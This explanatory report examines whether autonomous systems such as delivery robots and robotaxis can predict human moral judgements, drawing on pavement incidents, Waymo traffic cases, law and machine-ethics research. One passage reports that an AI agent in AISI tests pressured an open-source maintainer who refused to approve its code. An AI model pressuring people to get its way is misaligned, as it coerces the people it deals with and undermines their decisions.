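# Teaching AI systems to predict human moral judgements in autonomous settings

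## What is being predicted, and why an autonomous system would need it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for long stretches, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot or a software agent that carries out tasks online. Many of the people it affects did not buy it and cannot instruct it, but they have opinions about what it does to them. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral considerations into machines, have tried to teach systems to predict those opinions, so that a system is less likely to choose an act that people would probably judge wrong.

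Suppose a delivery robot meets a wheelchair user on a pavement too narrow for both to pass. The robot's owner has given it an address and a delivery time, and the local traffic code has no rule on who gives way. The robot can stop, reverse to the last driveway, drive off the kerb into the road, or creep forward until the wheelchair user backs up. Any of these could avoid a collision, but few people would consider them equally good.

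Something close to this happened in Pittsburgh. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman (2019) describes crossing a four-lane street in her power wheelchair and finding a robot stopped on the kerb ramp at the far side. It stayed there as the walk signal ran out. She was still in the road when the traffic light turned green, and she escaped by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up. The robot hit nobody, so it would pass a safety test that counted only collisions.

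### Four questions about one pavement

People arguing about such encounters tend to confuse four questions: what humans would do, what they would judge right, what the law requires, and what is right.

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act is wrong, permissible, required or blameworthy, and it can conflict with how that person behaves. John Roberts, a Chicago resident who appears in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, was walking with his family when a robot approached, and they dodged it. He thought it "a little off" that walkers should have to clear the one strip reserved for walking, and he has since launched a petition to suspend the robots across the city. A model fitted to the family's movements would predict that pedestrians make room for robots, but would miss the resentment that a model fitted to Roberts's verdict would predict.

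The legal answer depends on the place. According to Eastern Eye's *England moves closer to legalising delivery robots for retailers*, it is unclear in England, where the Highways Act 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements and UK law does not specifically recognise delivery robots, so operators run them in local trials while ministers prepare a reform. More than 20 American states count the robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. Pennsylvania is among them, and its Act 106 of 2020, passed the year after Ackerman's encounter, also requires the robots to give way to pedestrians and cyclists, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. Such a rule settles only part of the narrow-pavement case, because a robot that halts, as the one on Ackerman's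 ramp had, has arguably given way. Where there is no such rule, the whole case remains open.

A descriptive claim about morality says what people judge to be right or wrong, while a normative claim says what is right or wrong. "Most wheelchair users would call it wrong for the robot to hold its ground" is descriptive, and a survey could refute it. Refuting the normative claim "It is wrong for the robot to hold its ground" would take more than a survey, since a majority can be mistaken. (How much moral authority popular judgement has is disputed.) A judgement predictor is a model that takes a description or recording of a situation and an act, and outputs the verdict people would give, ideally with how many would say "wrong" and how many "permissible". Its outputs are all descriptive, so engineers who let them steer a robot are adding the normative claim that the robot should act on what people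 judge.

Predicting where people intend to go is different from predicting what they would think of a robot's conduct. In West Hollywood in September 2025, Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, was trying to overtake a Serve Robotics delivery robot on his mobility scooter. The robot moved across his path, first on one side and then on the other, and braked in front of him, and the two collided. *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision with delivery robot* (CBS News, 2025) reports the company's explanation that a safety system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had instead caused the robot to impede him. The sheriff's department saw no crime and did not investigate. Chaney-Gay objected mostly to the company's conduct, saying that its robots were already on the streets and it should have been able to account for someone like him.

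Chaney-Gay and Ackerman were both affected persons, meaning people affected by a system's act, whether or not they use the system. Pedestrians like them rely on norms, which are rules that members of a group expect one another to follow and disapprove of breaking, whether or not the rules are law. A plausible example is "Don't stand on the kerb ramp while someone in a wheelchair is trying to get off the road." Shared norms make prediction feasible. If every pedestrian judged by private criteria, last week's verdicts would be no guide to today's. Many norms are unwritten, so an engineer cannot just look them up.

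### Reasons to predict

The most familiar reason is that instructions leave gaps. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it can best follow the order by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor but specified the amount of dirt collected. Laws would leave similar gaps if machines had to follow them, because legislators assume that the humans applying them will do so flexibly, case by case, and already hold the background values that give the words their point. Russell and colleagues were writing about very capable future systems, and a robot delivering lunch has far fewer ways to go wrong. But its owner's order to arrive by half past twelve doesn't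 cover kerb ramps, and a robot without the background values has no basis for deciding what to do about them.

Another reason is that autonomous systems affect people who have not consented to them. A customer who orders a delivery has accepted some terms and can complain to the firm or cancel, but the wheelchair user has not agreed to anything. In Glendale, California, councillors at first did not know which company had put robots on the city's pavements, and one of them, Ardy Kassakhian, told MyJoyOnline that nobody had asked the council's permission. Software agents now affect third parties too. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, an agent pressured the human maintainer of a real open-source project, who refused to approve its code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to deliberately permissive test conditions and leaves open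 how likely it is elsewhere.

A prediction is a poor substitute for consent, however. At best, it gives absent people's interests some weight when the robot acts. It also cannot help when someone objects to the robot being there at all, because that person may disapprove of every option the robot is considering.

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, is such a person. She stood in front of an Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia until a crowd gathered and somebody called the police, who arrested her and cited her for disorderly conduct. She told reporters that she has obstructed the robots for months, typically delaying them by 10 to 15 minutes, and that she will carry on, according to Hindustan Times. In Sheffield, people have reportedly vandalised delivery robots. These reactions are sanctions, which penalise a breach of a norm and range from a honk or a complaint to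 a fine. A robot that plans its route without accounting for sanctions will misjudge its arrival time, so even an operator with no interest in ethics has a motive to predict them. But that motive extends to people's judgements only in so far as they lead to reactions. Roberts's family disapproved but stepped aside, and a robot that detected only resistance would have recorded a success.

Disapproval that nobody voices at the time can still reach the operator later, through politics. Toronto has barred delivery robots from its pavements since 2021, San Francisco confines them to less busy areas, and Chicago has banned them from two small parts of the city. In Britain, *My pavements are not for sale*, a campaign page from Living Streets, a charity for safer walking, reports that half of Britons think delivery robots should not be allowed on the pavement and four in five expect problems for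 blind and disabled pedestrians. According to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), the charity now wants an outright ban and cites YouGov polling in support. After Ackerman's account of one encounter spread online, Starship Technologies, which ran the Pittsburgh robots, had them back on campus within four days, but with people monitoring them more closely, which made the service more expensive to run.

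A city can evidently live with delivery robots without much uproar, even though nobody has installed a model of public morals in them. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 robots, all deployed by a single company, and in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* the official in charge of the programme told Tu that complaints are infrequent. Complaint counts probably understate disapproval, since a person has to be quite annoyed to write to a city office. Every so often, the official said, somebody reports that a robot "treated" them "brusquely", which is a complaint about manner that a log of collisions would not contain.

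### The case for rules, law and supervision

An autonomous system may not need to predict human moral judgements. The alternative is to write good safety rules, obey the law, and keep a person on call for whatever the rules do not cover. Regulators have taken roughly this course with cars. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The benchmark for safety is a careful and competent human driver. The government consulted until 9 September 2026 on ten principles that would define this standard in more detail. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* lists them, and they include following traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control of the vehicle, behaving predictably, and interacting safely with all road users, particularly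 vulnerable ones. One principle calls for predicting hazards, but none concerns what a bystander would think of the car.

Relying on written rules with a human fallback has considerable advantages. An inspector can read a rule and test whether a vehicle follows it, and a court can apply it. A learned predictor may be wrong for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, and an estimate of public opinion does not help a wheelchair user stuck in a live traffic lane. Human supervisors also already serve as a fallback. Engadget reports that nearly all the delivery companies now let their robots navigate for themselves, with supervisors stepping in only when absolutely necessary.

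If anything, the two best-documented incidents above support using rules. A rule against stopping on kerb ramps would have kept Ackerman out of the traffic, and Chaney-Gay needed the robot to keep its course while he overtook it. When the harm is physical and the situation recurs, a designer can write one rule for every machine in the fleet. In those cases, a judgement predictor would add cost and a new way to fail.

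Rules do worse when several acts are all safe and legal but people still prefer some to others. A robot that reverses ten metres to let someone pass and one that stops and makes them squeeze by may both satisfy every safety principle. The Roberts family's walk and the brusque robots of Santa Monica are examples. Supervision may not help either, because a supervisor steps in only when something raises an alarm, and a robot that is moving normally, or standing still on purpose, may raise none. Writing rules also requires prediction. A designer must realise that wheelchair users would object before writing the rule about kerb ramps, and someone must work out what vulnerable road users need before a robot can follow the instruction to "interact safely with vulnerable road users". Much of the disagreement is therefore about who does the predicting and when. Designers can do it in advance, ideally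 by asking wheelchair users, and write the results into rules. Or the system can do it on the spot, for combinations of circumstances that no designer listed. Having the system predict is worth the risks only if such combinations are common and its predictions are good, and neither can be assumed.

### From machine ethics to the 2015 research agendas

The journalist Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, but researchers first held a meeting on the subject in 2005, at a symposium. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) gave the field a lasting distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches. In a top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory or a list of duties and program the machine to apply it. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns its standards from examples or experience, somewhat as a child does. Hybrid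 approaches combine the two.

A predictor that learns from people's verdicts works bottom-up, but the early bottom-up work had a different aim. In 2007, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson showed that a program could, within a narrow domain, extract an ethical principle from examples of ethical judgements and use it to guide behaviour. They wanted the correct principle, so in their later work the program learned from professional ethicists, whom they thought likely to have it. Predicting how pedestrians will judge a robot requires learning from pedestrians, including those whose views an ethicist would consider mistaken.

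Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, published in January 2015, lists topics that a group of AI researchers thought the field should take up. It was the basis for an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. The topics under "machine ethics" include how an autonomous vehicle should trade a small probability of injuring a human against the near-certainty of a large material cost. They also include how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should engage the public on such trade-offs, and whether national standards should govern them. The public's role here is to be consulted about policy. The suggested techniques are reasoning from stored cases and ranking constraints in a hierarchy, both close to the top-down tradition.

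For the longer term, the published version of the agenda, by Russell and colleagues, recommends work on systems that learn values while running, because nobody can write out human preferences across broad domains. It names inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals or rewards that would explain observed behaviour, as a candidate method. Applied to the wheelchair user, this technique might reveal that she is heading for the pharmacy, and a robot could use that to stay out of her way. But her route would not show whether she would consider it wrong for the robot to make her wait.

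A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, comes nearest to the topic. It asks whether designers should formulate ethics directly or have systems learn it from human behaviour, brains and writings. The survey says that learned ethics may be hard to inspect, may misconstrue context and may overfit (match its training examples too closely to work on new ones), but that learning seems the easier way to get an objective result in a limited domain. It also asks how best to build systems that "learn ethical content from humans", how to estimate the damage from errors in what they learn, and which of the world's inconsistent values they should keep. The learned content is meant to make the machine ethical, which is a normative aim, and the survey does not ask whether a system could predict how the people affected by its act would judge it. On the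 practical issue, the survey supports the sceptics, saying that direct formulation is sufficient for self-driving cars and that the hard problem is a superintelligence acting freely in the world.

The agenda offered two options for a system well short of superintelligence, such as a pavement robot. Designers could write rules for it, or the machine could infer preferences. Predicting human moral judgements is a third option, and it needs its own methods.

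### The parts of a predictor

A working system has five parts, and each can fail separately.

- The target settles whose verdict the system predicts and on what question. "Would wheelchair users in this city call it wrong for the robot to stop here?" is a usable target. "Is this ethical?" is not, because it names no group whose answers could show a prediction to be mistaken.
- The data are evidence of those verdicts: what people say when asked, which of two acts they pick, how they behave, whom they honk at. Each source has its own bias. The Roberts family's sidestep, taken as a sign of approval, would teach a model the wrong lesson.
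- The model links situations to verdicts. For a situation *s*, an act *a* and a group *g*, it estimates *P(v | s, a, g)*, the probability that a member of the group would give the verdict *v*. Keeping the whole distribution matters, since an act that everyone finds mildly rude and an act that a tenth of people find outrageous can have the same average rating.
- The reading of the scene turns camera images and other sensor signals into the situation *s*. A perfect model of human judgement is useless on a robot that takes a kerb ramp for ordinary pavement, or fails to register that the walk signal is about to end.
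- The rule for action turns predicted verdicts into a choice. It might strike out any act that a sizeable minority would call wrong and take the quickest of the rest, or it might call a supervisor when the predictions are split. Stopping to wait for the supervisor is also an act, and on a kerb ramp it may be the worst one available, so the rule has to put it through the same prediction as the others.

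## How moral judgement departs from the law

The traffic code is the easiest substitute for a judgement predictor, because it already divides driving into the permitted and the forbidden, and an engineer can read it without running a survey. It is an imperfect substitute because people's moral judgements mostly match the law but not always: they condemn some lawful driving and approve of some unlawful driving. Driverless cars on public roads have already provided real cases, nearly all involving Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs by far the most robotaxis (driverless taxis) in the United States.

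### Four combinations

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, slowing traffic and holding it behind their patrol cars while somebody cleared debris ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a driverless Waymo edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating, until an officer swerved into the gap. The car then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

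This encounter ended with the car waiting in line, which was lawful and accepted. Most driving is both, so it seldom makes the news. The Frisc cites a UC Berkeley survey in which 60 percent of respondents felt safe around driverless cars, though that figure is about the cars in general and is little guide to how people judge any one manoeuvre. By early October, Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County for 2026, 82 of them while the Waymo was standing still, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A stationary car that somebody else runs into has usually broken no law, and few people would blame it.

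The beginning of the encounter is harder to classify. California makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a police officer's signal, but it is unclear whose will counts when the driver's seat is empty. Potter mentions no citation. The public was more entertained than outraged. A passenger's video drew over 3.3 million views, and a Reddit user called the episode an interesting corner case that needed some improvement. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, responded most harshly, citing the incident when it barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November.

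Driving into closed freeway lanes is a clearer case of an act that is both unlawful and condemned. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymos did so 11 times between 1 October and the company's recall of about 4,500 vehicles in November. Three of the entries came on a single day, and Waymo says that those cars hit nobody. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV nevertheless called the vehicles "an imminent hazard to public safety". Transport unions and road workers' associations also renewed their warnings, arguing that eye contact with a driver often keeps a maintenance crew safe. These workers are affected persons, and they objected to a risk, whether or not it had yet injured any of them.

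How strongly people condemn an unlawful act varies widely. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were running a drink-driving operation when a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it, spoke to a company representative through the car's speakers and reported a "glitch", then joked on Facebook that their citation books had no box for "robot", according to Popular Science. Waymos in Atlanta and Austin drew a more serious response when they drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company updated its software in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of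 the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. The U-turn and the school bus incidents are all moving violations, though the penalties differ, and a system that treated legality as a yes-or-no test would not distinguish between them.

The death of Kit Kat, a corner-shop cat killed by a Waymo in San Francisco's Mission district in October 2025, best shows how people can condemn conduct that was lawful as far as anyone has established. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars. A cat is property under California law, hitting one by accident is not in itself a crime, and no authority is known to have found that the car broke a traffic rule. But the lack of a ticket is weak evidence that the car broke no rule, because San Francisco police were told in an internal memo, obtained by NBC Bay Area, that they could not cite a car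 in driverless mode for a moving violation. The lack of a report to the DMV is also weak evidence, because The Frisc found that the company had not reported some far more serious incidents either.

Another Waymo ran over a dog the following month, and vets had to put it down. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* links the growing number of such incidents to a demand from the California Teamsters that the state revoke Waymo's licence. The Teamsters represent people who drive for a living, so their outrage is imperfect evidence of what the public thinks about these incidents.

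A standard formula from American negligence law helps explain why pets fall into this gap. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the precaution is to keep robotaxis off the road late at night, when cats are hard to see. Courts have traditionally valued a pet at its market price, which for a corner-shop cat is close to nothing, so *P × L* is tiny and no court would expect a company to give up its night-time fares. Tesla gives up some of them anyway. Its robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m., and when somebody asked why they could not run later, Elon Musk replied that the company was trying not to run over pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the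 dark". Musk may have had other reasons for the limit. But if the remark is accurate, Tesla is using a much larger *L* than a court would, and it makes commercial sense to do so after Kit Kat.

Acts that people approve of but the law forbids are the hardest to document, because traffic law already contains many of the exceptions people would want. A Waymo once swerved towards the oncoming lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in its path, and probably nobody would have wanted it to keep going straight. But American traffic codes commonly let drivers cross the centre of the road to get round an obstruction if they give way to oncoming traffic, so the swerve may have been legal.

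Illegal parking is a clearer breach of the law, but it is less clear whether people approve of it. A robotaxi will typically drop its passenger in a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a spot far from the destination, according to The Washington Times (2025). The passenger presumably approves, but San Francisco's parking officers gave Waymo 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to city data reported in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8300 parking tickets* (2026). Bus and tram passengers also have reason to object, since Waymos that parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles delayed the city's transit service by more than two hours in 2024. Whether this counts as "unlawful but approved" therefore depends on whom one asks, and a company that asks only its customers will overestimate approval.

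Sorting cases in this way also assumes that everyone agrees on the facts. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that on 20 November 2026 a Waymo drove through police tape at the scene of a crash that had seriously injured two people, got stuck in the intersection, and left only after an officer called the company. Waymo told the station that an officer tied the tape to a patrol car's bumper while its car was already waiting there, that the tape came loose and fell, and that its car inched forward until the officer signalled it to stop. A reader would probably condemn the car based on the first account but might not based on the second. A judgement predictor also works from a description, so whoever writes the description has a lot of influence over the verdict.

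### What legal compliance supplies, and what it omits

Law has advantages that even the most accurate prediction lacks. Its text is public, so a company can know in advance what officials expect of it, and a road worker can know what she is entitled to. Legal procedure lets the accused answer and requires somebody to give reasons. Law also makes a particular party responsible for putting things right. When the DMV barred Waymo from the freeways, it published its grounds and said that Waymo must show it has taken effective corrective action before the ban is lifted. The people who mourned Kit Kat had none of this. Even if a Waymo had carried an excellent model of their feelings about cats, the model would have been the company's private property, its outputs would have changed with each software update, and nobody could have appealed against its predictions.

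The law does not require most forms of courtesy. Traffic codes contain little about the brusque behaviour of Santa Monica's pavement robots, and discourtesy leads to legal action only when it persists. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* reports that Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop charging cars overnight at two lots where residents complained of lights and beeping, and that the dispute is going to court.

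It also leaves out discretion. Police officers enforce traffic rules selectively, and a driver who explains that she was rushing to a hospital may get a warning. The officers on Interstate 280 used another kind of discretion when they improvised a moving blockade without any contact with Waymo. A human driver would have understood at once what the swerving patrol car meant, even though the instruction was not in any legal code and the officers were relying on people to infer it.

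Some situations arise that no legislator foresaw. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymos stopped at the dead signals and in the middle of intersections. California requires drivers to treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, but legislators wrote that rule for humans and did not anticipate a stalled fleet. In Austin, as many as five Waymos got in the way of police and ambulance crews heading to a shooting. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry on 8 July 2026 about what he called "a disturbing trend" of such interference.

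California's legislature has since responded with Senate Bill 1246. Companies will face local penalties if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency, and will have to provide technicians who can come to the scene. But the law takes effect only on 1 July 2028 (Engadget, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*), two and a half years after the power cut. It is not difficult to predict how people will react to a robotaxi in front of an ambulance, but until then companies that want to know will have to work it out themselves.

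### California's notice of noncompliance

Until this summer, California could not sanction a driverless car for a moving violation the way it sanctions a person. A traffic ticket goes to a licensed driver and counts against their licence, and a robotaxi has no such driver. Parking fines were never a problem, because they attach to the vehicle. In Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026), an Austin official says that ticketing a parked driverless car is, if anything, more straightforward than ticketing an ordinary one.

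Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to an autonomous car's manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) says that an officer who sees an alleged violation may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving reasonably suggested a danger to others. A company that misses a deadline can lose its permit.

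The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company must fix. The company receives no fine or points, but repeated notices may affect its permit. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that this was an indirect mechanism and "not enforcement through money and points". Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at UC Berkeley, compared it to the regulation of a power plant that exceeds its pollution permit, where the regulator and the firm go back and forth until the firm complies or loses the permit. This suits a fleet, since one software change can correct every car. But a single illegal turn costs the company nothing directly, whereas parking tickets cost Waymo $957,008 in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, or roughly $115 each.

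Little public evidence shows how police have used the notices. Potter's account of the Interstate 280 incident, four months into the scheme, mentions no citation, and the DMV's statement on the freeway ban, reported by CBS News, refers to incidents but not notices. The DMV can also draw on manufacturers' reports. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) required manufacturers to start monthly reports on 26 August 2026 and file the first quarterly ones by 30 September. The new rules also let the department restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, and let emergency officials order a fleet out of an area within two minutes. A briefing paper for the California State Assembly calls the package the most significant update to the DMV's rules since driverless testing became legal in 2018.

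A judgement predictor could learn a good deal about traffic offences from the notices. Each one records a real act and an observer's disapproval of it, and the priority box gives a crude measure of how strong that disapproval is. But the predictor would learn nothing from them about cases like Kit Kat's, because an officer can issue a notice only for an alleged violation.

### Where the law asks for an ordinary person's judgement

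Much of traffic law relies on ordinary judgement, which makes the contrast between law and moral judgement less sharp. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. A driver there must also take "due care" for a pedestrian who is on the road outside a crosswalk. Neither rule gives a number, so a car that stays under the posted limit can still break the speed law in fog, depending on what a court thinks a reasonable driver would have done.

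Even a system designed only to obey the law therefore needs some model of human judgement, but it has to predict a particular kind of judge. A jury hears evidence and instructions on the law before it decides, while someone watching a clip on a phone hears neither. "Reasonable" also means more than "usual". If most drivers on a road exceed the limit, a model of their behaviour will treat speeding as normal, though a model of their judgements might not.

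Britain has built its regime for self-driving vehicles around a judgement of this kind. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Magistrates and juries have applied this test to people for years, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful driver.

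The Act's other requirement is that vehicles travel legally. A vehicle meets it if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so Parliament evidently did not expect perfect compliance, and "acceptably" also has to be interpreted. The standard is unfinished because the ten safety principles are still only proposals. When ministers announced early taxi pilots in June 2025, they aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Until the principles are final, nobody can say precisely what a vehicle would have to do to count as careful and competent at, for example, a broken traffic light.

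### Should a machine ever break the rules?

A careful and competent human driver sometimes breaks a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid centre line to pass a double-parked van after checking that the other lane is empty. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart asked the public about harder cases: whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or edge through a group of pedestrians.

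In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert group advising the European Commission reasoned that traffic rules are a means to road safety. It recommended working out where the rules should change, where a vehicle should be allowed to break them, and where it should hand control to a human who can decide whether to comply. Bin-Nun and colleagues (2022), in *How Should Autonomous Vehicles Drive?*, likewise treat compliance with traffic law as only part of good driving, and argue that developers should explicitly specify the behaviour they want. One way is to use a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority so that a car can break a lower-priority rule to follow a higher-priority one.

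The best-known case for strictness was made for a different setting, mainly that of software agents that do expert work on computers. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, these agents should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In their view, an agent should serve its principal (the person or body it acts for) only within the law, and refuse illegal orders. They worry about an official having a thousand tireless assistants willing to commit crimes. Their argument does not require a taxi to wait behind a van all afternoon, and the difference in stakes explains much of the apparent disagreement.

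The arguments for strictness also apply to self-driving cars. A person who breaks a rule to get round a van has made one decision and can answer for it. A company that programs the same exception changes the traffic rules for thousands of vehicles without having been elected to do so. It also has an interest in the outcome. SlashGear mentions reports that Waymo had made its software more aggressive to encourage confident driving, which might improve traffic flow and certainly shortens journeys. Companies will tend to find exceptions that suit their customers, and the 8,300 parking tickets suggest that this leads to frequent violations.

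Supporters of exceptions can reply that strict compliance, like an exception, is a policy for thousands of vehicles. If every car in a fleet refuses to cross a solid line, every double-parked van blocks a street and may hold up an ambulance. They can also accept the complaint about private lawmaking and propose that companies publish their exceptions and that a regulator approve them.

Advocates of strict compliance will say that this concedes their point, because an exception that a regulator has approved under a legal power is law, so a law-following car can use it. On this view, legislators should amend a bad rule rather than leave it in place while machines ignore it. That is a good answer when the legislature acts quickly. But amendments can be slow, as shown by a penalty for obstructing first responders that starts in 2028, and they can't cover situations that nobody has thought of.

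O'Keefe and colleagues have another reply to the charge of rigidity. Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would translate a few statutes into code, which does produce literal-minded behaviour. Current AI models can read laws in ordinary language, so they can take account of the exceptions and defences a lawyer would point to. A car built this way could apply the rule on obstructions and might go round the van lawfully. However, it would have to decide whether the van made crossing the line "necessary", which again requires predicting how a reasonable person would see it.

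The disagreement is therefore largely over who may decide that an exception applies. A car that breaks a rule because its own model predicts that people would approve has the weakest claim to decide. The prediction can be wrong or reflect the wrong people's views, and it doesn't warn anyone in the car's way. Predictions of approval are more useful earlier, when regulators set the rules. If a survey of affected people found that almost everyone wanted cars to cross the line to pass a double-parked van, and almost no one wanted them to stop in bus lanes for a passenger's convenience, a regulator could allow the first and forbid the second in advance.

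The European group's option of handing over to a human works for the van, because nothing is moving and a remote operator has time to look, but it works badly at speed. California's new rules require companies to provide a link for first responders and to answer it within 30 seconds. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers more than half a mile in that time.

Letting a car break a rule is also only as safe as the car's ability to recognise the situation, because a car that cannot reliably tell when a lane is closed cannot judge when it would be acceptable to drive down it. The Waymos in the closed freeway lanes had not determined that breaking the rule was justified. Waymo's June recall covered nearly 3,900 cars after its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

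## How people judge a machine compared with a person

If a man had been standing on the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh instead of the robot, Ackerman could have shouted at him to move, and she might have judged him differently. Such a difference would be a problem for a judgement predictor, because most of the verdicts it could learn from are about people. Court reports, advice columns and surveys of moral opinion mainly describe what humans do to one another, but a predictor used in a delivery robot has to predict how people would judge the robot.

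The predictor's estimate, *P(v | s, a, g)*, has terms for the situation, the act and the group judging it, but none for who performs the act. Adding the agent as another variable shows the error a designer risks by training on human acts:

*gap = P(v | s, a, machine, g) − P(v | s, a, human, g)*

Experiments suggest that the gap between how people judge a machine and how they judge a person varies in size and direction with the question asked, the dilemma, and what people know about who built or supervises the machine. If so, designers can't use judgements of people to predict judgements of machines without correction, or apply the same correction in every case.

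### Wrongness, blame and who bears it

A "moral judgement" of a machine can involve wrongness, blame and responsibility, and studies often mix the three. Wrongness concerns the act, such as whether the robot should have stopped on the ramp. Blame concerns how much criticism someone deserves for the act. Excuses can reduce blame, so nobody blames a man who blocks the ramp because he has fainted. Responsibility, as used here, concerns who bears the blame. For Ackerman's robot, the candidates are the machine, Starship Technologies and any employee who was monitoring it.

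A predictor that doesn't separate wrongness from blame will give bad advice. People may agree that an act was wrong and still blame the robot very little because they think the company is at fault. If the robot treats low blame as approval, it will repeat the act.

### The runaway mine train

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) made the first comparison of people's moral judgements about robots and humans, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the scenario, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will hit a wall. A repairman, or a repair robot, can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed it more if it didn't. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) later compared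 Japanese and American participants in two further experiments and found parallel patterns of blame. A model trained only on judgements about human repairmen would underestimate how much people blame a robot for not switching the train.

Chen and Xie (2026) reused the mine train scenario in *The Alignment Target Problem*, surveying 1,002 American adults in August 2025. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether switching the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

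| Who is judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming it to switch the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The man and the robot got the same score on permissibility. On what they should do, the robot scored 5.6 points higher. That difference is in the same direction as the one Malle and colleagues found, but it could easily be due to chance. With roughly 250 people per version, the margin of error on a difference is about plus or minus eight points, so there could be a modest gap on either question. Neither question asked about blame, so the results are not evidence for or against the earlier finding on blame.

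Mentioning the engineers made people stricter, lowering permissibility by eight or nine points. Each comparison is borderline on its own (*p* between 0.027 and 0.053), but the two versions that mention engineers gave similar results, which makes the drop more believable. On the question of what should happen, the engineers scored 13.4 points below the unexplained robot (*p* = 0.001). This is a problem for anyone building a dataset, because the extra words changed about one verdict in eleven. They told participants almost nothing new, since somebody programs every repair robot.

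Even the two questions in the table sometimes drew conflicting answers from the same participant. Of the 333 participants who called switching the train impermissible, 89 still said it should be done.

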